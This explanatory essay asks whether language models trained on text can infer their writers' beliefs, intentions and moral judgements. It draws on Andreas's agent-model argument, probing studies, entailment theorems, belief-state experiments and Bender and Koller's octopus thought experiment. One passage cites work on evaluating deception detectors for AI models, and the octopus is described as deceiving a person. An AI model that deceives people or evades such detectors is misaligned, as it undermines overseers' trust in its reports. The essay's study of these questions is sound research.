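# Whether language models can infer human intentions, beliefs and judgements from text

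## The question and the terms it uses

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. People wrote most of the text they learn from, and it reflects what those people believed and wanted and how they judged one another. The question is whether a model that learns from this text also learns something about the minds behind it. William Rathje (2024) gave a qualified yes in *Learning When Not to Measure*, a theoretical paper on the ethics of such models. He wrote that language models reason over "textual samples that project human intentions, propositional attitudes, and autonomous judgements", and not simply over material objects.

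The remark comes in a passage about whether a model could acquire an "ethical compass" of its own, and Rathje's larger worry is that training may confuse Kantian respect for persons with the comparison of resources. But the contrast he draws is of wider interest. A photograph of a closed shop is a record of the shop, whereas the message "don't bother, it's shut" is a record of somebody who believes the shop is shut and wants somebody else to stay at home.

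Rathje qualifies the claim later in the paper, in reply to Emily Bender and colleagues, who warned in 2021 that language models mimic the forms of language without the thoughts that go with them. He thinks this misplaces the problem, because the utterances in the training data did have thoughts behind them. But the model receives only the text of a great many authors, whose intentions are "removed by multiple layers of mediation".

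He does not list the layers, but an example can illustrate them. Ana texts a friend that the shop is shut. The friend repeats it on a neighbourhood forum in his own words, perhaps adding a joke. A developer's crawler copies the page, and filtering software keeps or discards it. If the page is kept, training adjusts the model's internal settings very slightly in response to it, and adjusts them again for an enormous number of pages by other people. Any influence Ana's belief still has on the model is small and mixed with the influence of all those other pages.

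Rathje's sentence contains two claims. The first, that text carries traces of its writers' minds, is hard to deny. The second, that a model *reasons over* those traces, is a hypothesis about what happens inside a trained network, and Rathje ran no experiment to test it. He argues that because fields such as law and medicine require good ethical judgement as well as knowledge, a model that does well in them has probably learned norms along with facts. How far performance can support that conclusion depends on how these systems learn.

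### How a model learns, and how researchers look inside

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the basic task as next-token prediction, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes the probability that it comes next, given everything so far:

P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, token₂, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a trained model puts most of the probability on "be" as the next token. During training, a loss function scores each prediction against the token that came next in the text, usually as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to reduce the loss slightly. To produce text, the model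 picks a likely token, appends it and repeats the process.

Pretraining applies this procedure to a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues any passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, and then on human rankings of alternative replies, to make its outputs more helpful, honest and harmless in the raters' judgement.

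Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a model does nothing but predict tokens because it learned by predicting them. This reasoning leaves out post-training, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system learned to do. Rejecting it leaves open the possibility that a model learned about beliefs in order to predict text, but does not show that it did.

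Researchers can study what information a language model's internal activity carries by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from that activity. For example, in a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are" because the subject is "keys", though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers record the model's activity on many such sentences, train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones, and test it on new sentences. If the probe does well, the activity carries information about grammatical number.

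A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. So researchers also alter the model's internal activity and check whether its output changes as predicted. In a 2022 experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Without such a check, probes can mislead. Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that probes trained to pick out true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that was only correlated with truth in the examples.

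### Believing that the shop is shut

A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false. For example, Ana might believe, hope or fear that the shop is shut. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, philosophers usually sort these attitudes into two groups. Beliefs, suspicions and expectations are supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit desires, wishes and hopes. A belief is true if and only if the world is as the believer takes it to be. People routinely use beliefs and desires together to predict what others will do. If Ana wants bread and believes the shop is shut, she will probably go elsewhere.

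If Ana believes the shop is shut when it is open, her belief is false, but the sentence "Ana believes the shop is shut" is still true because it describes what she believes. To predict whether she will walk to the shop, you need to know what she believes, and you will get it wrong if you rely on the shop's opening hours. Psychologists used this distinction to design the false-belief task, in which people predict what someone with a false belief will do.

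Replacing one name with another for the same thing can seem to make a true report of someone's belief false. Suppose a shop's sign reads "Rossi's", but people in the street call it the Yellow Door. Ana has heard that the Yellow Door is shut today and doesn't know that it is the same shop as Rossi's, where she is heading to buy bread. "Ana believes that the Yellow Door is shut" is true, but "Ana believes that Rossi's is shut" looks plainly false. Outside the report, changing the name makes no difference to the truth, because if the Yellow Door is shut, so is Rossi's.

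The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* is Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is strong but does not believe that Clark Kent is. Gottlob Frege, who posed the puzzle in 1892, answered that a name after "believes that" stands for a way of thinking of its bearer rather than the bearer itself. Pronouns are a problem for this answer. Jane can point at Clark Kent and truly say "Lois believes that he is strong", but the word "he" doesn't indicate how Lois thinks of him. Some philosophers reject Frege's starting point and hold that "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is true, however misleading it sounds. Whichever side is right about what the reports mean, predicting where Ana will go takes some grasp of how she thinks of the shop, which can't be learned from facts about the shop.

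Saul Kripke linked words to beliefs with a principle called Disquotation, which is roughly that a person who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Text can mislead a reader about the writer's beliefs when any of these conditions fails. Liars are not sincere, people who repeat slogans may not have reflected, and someone who misuses a word may not believe what the sentence literally expresses. Training text seldom comes with labels showing whether the conditions hold, so a human reader has to infer this from the rest of the page and from knowledge of people.

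Rathje also had intentions and judgements in mind. A communicative intention is what a speaker or writer wants to convey and bring about with an utterance. Paul Grice built a theory of meaning on such intentions. Ana wants to tell her friend that the shop is shut and to spare her friend a walk. In this debate, a judgement is a person's verdict, mainly that an act is right, wrong, fair or blameworthy.

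### Whose mind?

The most obvious mental states to infer are the writer's. Ana's belief is an unobserved cause of her message, which statisticians call a latent variable. Her message is imperfect evidence of that belief, because she would have sent the same words if she were lying.

Inferring what a character believes is different from inferring what the author believes or intends. Suppose a novelist writes, "Ana hurried past. The shop, she was sure, was shut," after telling readers a page earlier that its door was open. The novelist has no belief about any actual shop, but to follow the story, a reader has to attribute a false belief to Ana and distinguish it from the novelist's intentions. The novelist's aim, such as setting up a missed meeting, might be much harder to infer than Ana's belief, which the sentence states almost directly. A model's success at inferring what characters think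 is therefore weak evidence that it can infer what authors think or intend.

A model might also infer a judgement that many writers share. Suppose Ana tells her neighbour the shop is shut, though she knows it is open, so that she can get the last loaf herself. Most people who wrote about this would call it mean, and a model could learn that pattern without inferring anything about any one of them. Rathje suggests that models take in the judgements of large and varied groups of people, "averaging them out into a statistical realization of moral norm". But an average can misrepresent the people it is drawn from. If half the writers excuse a lie and half condemn it, "somewhat wrong" may be nobody's opinion. Rathje also reports value pluralists' complaint that models trained on large samples of public discussion will tend towards majority standards and erase the views of people who write less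 or are quoted less.

His remark about mediation concerns the intentions of individual authors, while his remark about averaging concerns a norm that belongs to no one in particular. Heavy mediation makes it harder to recover what Ana thought, but it may interfere little with learning what people in general think of lying about bread, because the quirks of individual writers partly cancel out.

### Right answers, representations and attitudes

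Suppose a model reads the story and answers that Ana will walk past the shop. At a minimum, it has given the correct answer. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance on a task from the competence that the task is meant to reveal, and Millière and Buckner stress how easily language models can show one without the other. A model may answer correctly because the test item, or something close to it, was in its training data, or because a superficial pattern happens to match the right answer. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case, a machine that converses intelligently by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Language models are not literally like that, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, but they do sometimes solve a problem and fail on a trivial variation of it. A model may also have the competence but answer wrongly because of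 some incidental feature of the question.

A stronger claim is that the model internally represents Ana's belief. Millière and Buckner set out two conditions that theories of representation have largely converged on. An internal state must reliably carry information about the thing represented, which a probe can test, and the system must use that information to produce its behaviour, which requires an intervention to test. Philosophers usually also require that a representation can be wrong. If bees as well as flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, one could say that the state means "fly or bee" and is always correct. To say that it means "fly", and that the frog sometimes gets it wrong, one needs an account of what the state is for. Evolution can supply that account for frogs, and the candidate for a network is its training history.

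When a model wrongly predicts that Ana will go into the shop, researchers can check whether the probe's output is "Ana believes it is open". They can then shift the model's internal activity towards "Ana believes it is shut" and see whether the prediction becomes correct. If it does, that is some evidence, though not proof, that the model had represented her belief wrongly.

Whether a model itself has beliefs or intentions is a separate question. A network might represent that Ana believes the shop is shut without having any beliefs of its own. Some sceptics regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category error, and others allow it as a convenient fiction. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a more generous view, interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it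 has them explains its behaviour well. They turn to this view because models can coin a new name for a new thing, which is hard to explain if models only pass on meanings from their training text. They emphasise that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have such attitudes and requires neither consciousness nor intelligence.

The same evidence can therefore count for more on one view than on another. For an interpretationist, rich enough behaviour could settle whether a model has attitudes, without any examination of its internal states. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's stricter 2024 proposal, summarised by Millière and Buckner, an internal state counts as belief-like only if it tracks the truth, coheres with other such states, can be read by the same method across different subjects, and guides what the model outputs. They argue that current measurement methods do not meet that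 standard.

### How much of this is about text?

Strictly, the question concerns a system that has only text to go on, and leading models no longer fit that description. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, Google pretrained Gemini 3 Pro on text, code, images, audio and video, then post-trained it on human-preference data and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn high scores. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that the company also trains its models on users' chats. A model that learns from chats and ratings gets people's reactions to what it has just written, which it could not get from old web pages.

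The other large developers also train their models to do more than predict text. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a safety report published with the model, refers to grading during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes hiring workers to choose between outputs.

If one of these systems infers beliefs well, that alone doesn't show whether it learned the skill from text. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying base models with text-only pretraining, or small models they train from scratch on text they control. These models are mostly older or weaker than the systems people now use, so their failures provide little evidence about what a larger text-only model could do.

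Human feedback may also give a model's internal states the function of representing things outside language. Millière and Buckner recount a 2025 argument by Mollo and Millière that next-token prediction alone gives those states no clear function of this kind. Post-training on human preferences can provide one, they argue, because it favours states that help to produce factually accurate answers. On that view, a model could represent the outside world without processing images, and adding images would not be enough to make it do so. If the argument is right, we should expect a base model and the assistant built from it to differ in what they represent, even where they give the same answers.

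Developers have also added a layer of mediation beyond those Rathje had in mind. Anthropic and Google both train models on synthetic data, which other models generated. If one of those other models writes "Ana was sure the shop was shut", no person wrote the sentence directly, and any human belief or intention it reflects has already passed through that model's training.

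## How predicting text can reveal what its writers believe and intend

During pretraining, a language model receives people's text but never observes their beliefs. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that such a model might still come to represent beliefs and intentions, because what a writer believes and wants affects which words come next. A model that infers these states can therefore predict the words better.

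### From beliefs and desires to words

Andreas starts from the belief-desire-intention model, a general account of action that he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs *B* about how the world is and desires *D* about how it should become. From these the agent forms an intention *I*. If the intention is to communicate something, carrying it out produces an utterance *U*. A body of text is then the result of many writers going through these steps:

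(*B*, *D*) → *I* → *U*

Each arrow stands for a probability rather than a rule, since two people with the same beliefs and desires may form different intentions, and the same intention can be worded in many ways. For example, Ana believes the shop is shut, wants to save her friend a walk, intends to warn her friend, and texts "don't bother, it's shut". The model is given only the text message, not the belief, desire or intention behind it.

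It might seem that predicting *U* requires knowing only how words tend to follow one another. Andreas's counterexample is a text that begins by promising the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, and general knowledge about root vegetables is little help with the rest of the sentence. A good prediction depends on what else a person who believed it would be likely to believe. The same point can be put as an equation:

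P(next words | text so far) = Σ P(next words | writer, text so far) × P(writer | text so far)

The sum runs over all the kinds of writer who might have produced the text, and the last term is an inference about which kind did. A network's predictions must match the result to be as good as possible, though the network doesn't have to calculate it this way.

Andreas claims that actual models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it. Andreas also claims that these representations drive what the model generates, much as a person's state of mind drives what that person says. Researchers can test the first claim with probes and the second with interventions. Neither claim implies that the model has beliefs of its own. If the writers in the training data disagree about something,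 Andreas sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about it.

Andreas gives examples from a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. In one prompt, Pat, a physicist, watches a bowling ball and a leaf being dropped in a vacuum chamber, and the model wrote that Pat predicts they will fall at the same rate. When the prompt instead described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and added that this is wrong. Pat is a character, so the example is not evidence about whether the model can infer an author's beliefs. After the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", the same model wrote that the mother always made it when the narrator was a child. Nobody with coherent beliefs would write both statements, and Andreas counts this as a failure to model the author.

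### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas also built a toy encyclopedia for which he knew what every author believed. Its articles are made up of simple propositions, such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, even where the two sets contradict each other. The three types are equally common. A single author writes each article by listing propositions he or she believes.

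He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, which most current language models use. The training data did not indicate who wrote each article.

When Andreas sampled new articles from the trained network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. So the network had not blended everyone's beliefs into one average article. A linear probe of the network's activity at an article's fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on unseen articles. When Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions in 89% of samples and O-type propositions in the rest.

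Whether 98% is impressive depends on how much the opening of an article gives away. This is easy to calculate if the sets A and B have no propositions in common and are the same size, and if authors choose at random from what they believe. An A-type author then always writes statements from A, while an O-type author does so half the time. The chance that an O-type author writes *n* statements from A in a row is 2⁻ⁿ. Since the types are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

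P(A-type | *n* statements, all from A) = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ⁿ)

This is 2/3 after one statement and 32/33 after five. A single statement from B would show that the author was O-type after all.

The best strategy after five statements is to guess A-type if all five come from A, B-type if all five come from B, and O-type if they come from both. This strategy is always right about A-type and B-type authors. It is wrong about an O-type author only when all five statements come from the same set, which has a probability of 1/16. Overall accuracy is therefore (1 + 1 + 15/16) / 3 = 47/48, or 97.9%.

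If the fifth token was the fifth statement, the probe did about as well as any method could. Andreas says only that A and B are distinct, and doesn't specify that they have nothing in common or that each proposition is one token. But the arithmetic suggests roughly this setup. If each proposition took three tokens, the network would have reached only the second statement by the fifth token, and the best possible accuracy would be 5/6, or 83%. Any overlap between A and B would also lower the best possible accuracy.

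The calculation also shows why training favours the inference. After five statements from A, an ideal predictor gives a probability of 65/66 that the next will also come from A. A predictor that ignored authorship would still give one half. If the next statement comes from A, this part of the loss is 0.015 for the ideal predictor and 0.69 for the one that ignores authorship.

The encyclopedia leaves out most of what the belief-desire-intention model describes, because its authors have no goals and address no one. Andreas acknowledges that real people write to achieve goals and that their beliefs are too complicated to list. He also cites findings from real text, including one that a single unit in a network trained on product reviews tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

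Andreas doesn't discuss another difficulty. An author who believed nothing in A, but was paid to copy statements from it, would write exactly the same articles as an A-type author. The network inferred which set an author was writing from, and Andreas stipulated that authors believe what they write.

### Authors who resemble one another

The encyclopedia has three types of author, and a model can learn them from thousands of articles. But many people on the web have written only a little, so a model has to predict what they will write from their resemblance to others. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group similar authors into "personas". For example, truthful authors might share a formal style, which a model could use to predict whether the next statement will be true.

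Researchers tested this by training small transformers on equations from invented agents. Every arithmetic operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, and agents differed in how often they used the true one. In one version of the data, some agents were reliable about every operator and others about none. In another, each agent was reliable about only some operators, with little overlap between agents. The researchers then introduced new agents, trained the model on their equations for three operators, and tested what it predicted for a fourth.

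When the data contained consistently truthful and untruthful groups, the model predicted that a truthful newcomer would also be truthful about the fourth operator. Without such groups, its predictions showed no clear pattern. It even predicted false answers from the most truthful newcomer, because the agent that newcomer most resembled had been wrong about that operator. A model could misjudge a real writer in the same way if the writer's opinions are unusual for people who write in the same style.

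Joshi and colleagues also found signs of personas in a real model. They trained a probe on the activity of Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, as it processed a question and before it began to answer. The probe predicted moderately well whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65%. Further training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, but the same amount of training on ordinary trivia did not raise it. Joshi and colleagues caution that the shared features might be superficial. For instance, many of the questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often correct.

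### What cooperative speakers leave out

Andreas argues from plausibility and examples, but there is a proof for one narrow kind of meaning, entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is, as "Ana has two cats" entails "Ana has a cat". In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) asked whether the probabilities of texts are enough to work out which sentences entail which others.

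They begin with imaginary speakers who choose at random among all the sentences they believe. Let P(*xy*) be the probability that a text begins with sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*. With such speakers, *x* entails *y* if and only if

P(*xy*) = P(*xx*)

Everybody who believes "Ana has two cats" (*x*) also believes "Ana has a cat" (*y*), so after saying *x* they are as likely to say *y* as to repeat *x*. If *y* were "Ana has a dog", some people who said *x* would not believe *y* and would never say it, so P(*xy*), the probability of *x* followed by *y*, would be lower than P(*xx*).

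Nobody talks like this, so the authors turn to speakers who follow Grice's principles of cooperative conversation. These speakers prefer texts that tell a listener a lot about what they believe, and they avoid long or complicated ones. Writing $ for the end of a text, *x* now entails *y* if and only if

P(*xy*) / P(*x*$) = P(*yy*) / P(*y*$)

Each side of the equation compares the probability of saying *y* with the probability of stopping. On the right-hand side, *y* is a repetition, so it gives the listener nothing new. If the two sides are equal, *y* adds nothing new after *x* either, which means that *x* entails *y*. A model trained on this text learns an average over speakers with many different beliefs, and the equation still holds for that average. Blending many authors makes it hard to recover what any one of them thought, but it does not necessarily destroy information about what their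 sentences mean.

The theorem assumes a model whose probabilities are all exact. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing pairs of four-word sentences for entailment using raw counts would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the number in GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷. In their experiment, which used an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible worlds, the test separated entailed from non-entailed pairs, though imperfectly.

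In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. Entailed sentences were more likely to follow than other sentences, although in theory they should be unusually unlikely because they are redundant. The researchers therefore had to reverse the test's sign. The reversed test detected entailment well above chance on the broad datasets, and generally did so better in models that were better at predicting text.

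The reversal seems to occur because people are more redundant than Grice's principles suggest. In samples of books, encyclopedia articles, news and reviews, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences already followed from the five before them. By a conservative estimate, an ideally concise speaker would produce fewer than one such sentence in 20,000. About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions. For example, one customer complained about a lemon in his beer, then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. The researchers had not fully explained the reversal. Sentences built with "and" or "or" mostly fitted the original theory.

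A language model learns from how people actually write, so it isn't limited by a theorist's mistaken assumptions about them. But inferring meanings from the model's probabilities requires correct assumptions about writers, and in this case a reasonable set of assumptions gave the wrong sign.

### Tracking a hidden state

A model might arrive at the right probabilities in many different ways. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) investigated what a network has to keep track of internally. They generated training data with hidden Markov models, imaginary machines that move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. In this work, a "belief state" is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after reading the text so far, not a writer's belief. In the encyclopedia, the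 belief state would be the probabilities of A-type, B-type and O-type.

One of their simplest machines emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and then starts again. An observer who comes in at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the machine is:

| Digits seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
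| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In three of the four rows, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, although the observer knows much more in the last row than in the first. A network that kept only its next-digit prediction would lose this knowledge and predict later digits less accurately. To predict well throughout a text, a network has to retain any distinction that could affect what comes later.

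Shai and colleagues trained transformers on data from two more complicated machines and used linear regression to look for the belief states in the networks' internal activity. For one machine, the ideal observer's belief states form a fractal when plotted, and the same fractal appeared in the network's activity. The other machine emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match, so many of its belief states give the same next-digit prediction. Distances between the network's internal states corresponded closely to distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and much less closely to distances between next-digit predictions (0.31). Both machines were small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and the researchers did not test whether the networks used the belief-state representations to update their predictions.

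More recent work uses text closer to ordinary language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had an existing language model write 400,000 short documents while he pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions, changing direction about every 20 tokens. He deliberately made the directions hard to spot in the text. He then trained a much smaller model from scratch on the documents. A probe on the small model identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the writing model. A control model, trained on text in which the directions changed in a different pattern, reached 52%, so most of the accuracy came from recognising the directions themselves and a smaller part from learning how one led to another.

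This is good evidence that a transformer can detect an unlabelled influence on fairly natural prose. A writer's mood might be a comparable influence, shifting gradually over a page. But no person wrote the documents, and the hidden variable was not a mental state.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a more general theorem. They treat text as the product of hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment. If a model has learned to predict the next token perfectly, then under certain conditions its internal representation of a text is approximately

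**A** × log P(concepts | text) + **b**

where **A** is a fixed matrix and **b** a fixed vector. In other words, the model represents how probable each combination of concepts is, in a form that simple linear probes might be able to read. The approximation depends on the text almost settling which concepts produced it. That may be reasonable for the topic of a news story. It is a strong assumption for a writer's private aims, and Liu and colleagues themselves note that a speaker's intent can shape a sentence without being observable in it.

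### When different minds produce the same words

All these results concern hidden causes that make a difference to the text. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be two states of mind that could lie behind a message *U*. According to Bayes' rule,

P(*M*₁ | *U*) / P(*M*₂ | *U*) = [P(*U* | *M*₁) / P(*U* | *M*₂)] × [P(*M*₁) / P(*M*₂)]

When both states make the message equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1, and reading the message doesn't change the odds. If one in twenty people who text that a shop is shut is lying, and the liars use the same words as everyone else, an ideal reader should be 95% confident that Ana is sincere. Always answering "sincere" would be right for 95% of such messages without distinguishing liars from honest people.

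Later text can help distinguish an honest Ana from a dishonest one. If the friend replies "I'm outside and it's open", an honest Ana will probably be surprised, while a dishonest one may make excuses. Because some documents continue like this, a good predictor should keep track of the possibility that she is lying, for the same reason that the observer of the digit machine should remember its place in the cycle. The predictor has much less evidence of a lie that nobody ever exposes.

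Jokes and fiction raise the same problem, often because the clue to the writer's intention is outside the text. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) compare pretraining to overhearing conversations that switch at random between speakers and years every few minutes. If you heard that a woman drew her sword and shouted that heretics must die, you would have to consider whether the speaker was recounting medieval history, telling a fantasy story or playing a video game. A human reader would normally know what kind of text they were reading.

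It isn't clear whose state of mind a language model should infer from a ghostwritten speech. The speechwriter wants to satisfy a client, the politician wants votes, and the words may not express what either of them believes. Andreas's model assigns each utterance to one agent with one set of beliefs and desires. He accepts that this is a simplification, and that real training data includes text written with no particular communicative intention and text produced by automated processes.

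Writers also leave out what they expect readers to know. Almost no one writes that bakeries have floors, though almost everyone believes it. How often a statement appears is therefore a poor measure of how many people believe it. A model can partly make up for this by learning what people take for granted from other things they write. If Ana writes that she dropped a loaf and had to throw it away, she is assuming there is a floor without mentioning it.

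Beliefs and desires are also hard to separate. If Ana walks past the bakery, she may think it is shut, or she may have bread at home. Learning that she wanted bread would make it more likely that she thinks the shop is shut. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this problem for attributing beliefs to language models themselves, where observers are unsure about both the beliefs and the goals. Human writers are easier for a model to interpret because most people want fairly ordinary things, so its inferences should be least reliable for people with unusual motives.

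Transformers may at first treat a writer's beliefs and desires as more independent than they are. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data from five hidden processes running side by side. Representing every combination of the processes' states would have taken 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. The networks ended up using about 11. When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking inaccurate, the networks still began by tracking the processes separately, and where the noise was strong, the error went away only with further training. Tracking belief and desire separately would also be inaccurate, because evidence about one changes what a reader should conclude about the other. Nobody has tested whether networks make the same error with mental states, so this remains a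 conjecture.

A model could predict text perfectly without representing what its writers actually believe. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary of the text so far that is as useful as the full text for predicting the rest. This definition doesn't refer to the process that produced the text, and infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data. Shai and colleagues expect a network to reflect the smallest of them. A model that tracked the beliefs each author appears to hold in writing could therefore predict as well as one that tracked actual beliefs, provided the difference never showed in the text.

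Varied text would often show whether a writer really believes something or is only pretending to. Someone who believes a shop is shut will probably go elsewhere for bread, be surprised to see a customer come out, and apologise if it turns out to be open, while someone who is pretending will slip up in some of these situations. One belief explains all of this behaviour, and a model that learned each pattern separately would need far more examples. This is the best reason to expect prediction to lead towards something like belief, and it is stronger for people who write a lot about what they do than for the author of a single text message.

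Training may not find such a compact solution. Andreas points out that decades of attempts to learn grammar from unlabelled text often produced the wrong hidden structure, even with models much more constrained than neural networks. A few dozen labelled examples improved the results dramatically. He suggests that a small number of documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might similarly improve language models.

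## Arguments that text alone cannot convey intentions, and the replies

The inference argument assumes that people's words carry information about what they were trying to convey. Some linguists and philosophers think text alone cannot provide this information. Their objections draw on Paul Grice's 1957 theory of what it is to mean something.

Grice set aside the sense in which smoke means fire, since nobody intends anything by smoke. On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance only if he or she intends that

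1. the hearer will respond in some way, for example by forming a belief,
2. the hearer will recognise that the speaker intends this, and
3. the hearer will respond at least partly because of recognising it.

Suppose Ana wants her neighbour to believe the shop is shut. She could walk past his window with an empty bread bag and hope he draws the conclusion. Even if he does, she hasn't told him anything, because she didn't intend him to notice that she wanted him to believe it. She could also take him to see the closed shutters. He would realise what she wanted him to believe, but he would believe it because of the shutters. If she texts him "don't bother, it's shut", she satisfies all three conditions, because she intends him to believe the shop is shut, to recognise that intention, and to believe it because she told him.

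On this account, understanding a message means working out an intention the writer wanted the reader to work out. Text should therefore reveal communicative intentions better than hidden motives. But writers choose their words for particular readers, so a stranger who found Ana's message would not know which shop she means, though her neighbour does.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, use a similar account of meaning to argue against claims that language models understand language. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, which pairs expressions *e* with the communicative intentions *i* that people can use them to convey. Understanding an expression then means retrieving *i* given *e*.

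To infer what a speaker intends, a listener first works out the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across its uses, and then combines it with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", for example, the listener has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on form cannot learn either conventional meanings or intentions, because both involve things outside language.

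In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has. The octopus can't help her. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with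 this!"

Today's assistants give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus story is a poor guide to what systems trained largely on text can write. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that these assistants were trained on many accounts of bear attacks, while the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from. Neither point settles whether such a system can work out anyone's intentions.

### What the octopus could work out

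The story runs together three claims. The octopus can't connect "rope" with ropes, which is a problem about words for objects. Its messages don't express the intentions A attributes to them. And it can't tell what A and B intend by theirs. Only the last claim directly concerns whether a model can infer people's intentions. (The octopus isn't a good example of a system without intentions, since it wants company and sets out to deceive A.)

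Bender and Koller write that without a way to form and test hypotheses about the speakers' intentions, "reconstructing them from the forms alone is hopeless". But they also stipulate that the octopus predicts B's replies very accurately, and it's hard to see how it could do that without learning something about intentions.

Suppose it has rained for a week and A writes, "Lovely weather again." B's reply will depend on whether A means it. The octopus can't see the rain, but it has read A's complaints about a leaking roof and wet firewood, and it has learned that B answers cheerful remarks with sympathy after such complaints. To predict replies like this one, the octopus needs some internal state that differs between sarcastic and sincere remarks. As in Andreas's inference argument, the octopus has learned something about what A intended, even though it doesn't know what rain is.

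The octopus can also test its guesses to some extent. If it guesses that a remark is sarcastic and B replies as though the remark were sincere, that counts against the guess. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare an advanced octopus to scientists who form hypotheses about things too small to see. They admit that direct evidence of language models forming such hypotheses is limited, and they have no firm view on whether the octopus represents the catapult.

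Bender and Koller's second thought experiment is about a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The training data includes no compiler and no examples of what the programs do when they run, so it lacks the code's meaning. Ordinary text is less restricted, because it sometimes includes an explanation of why someone said something, such as "I meant the other shop" or "she only said it to get rid of him". This is like having the results for some of the code. Such explanations can help the octopus learn which remarks tend to go with which aims, although they are still text and can't give it any experience of a rope.

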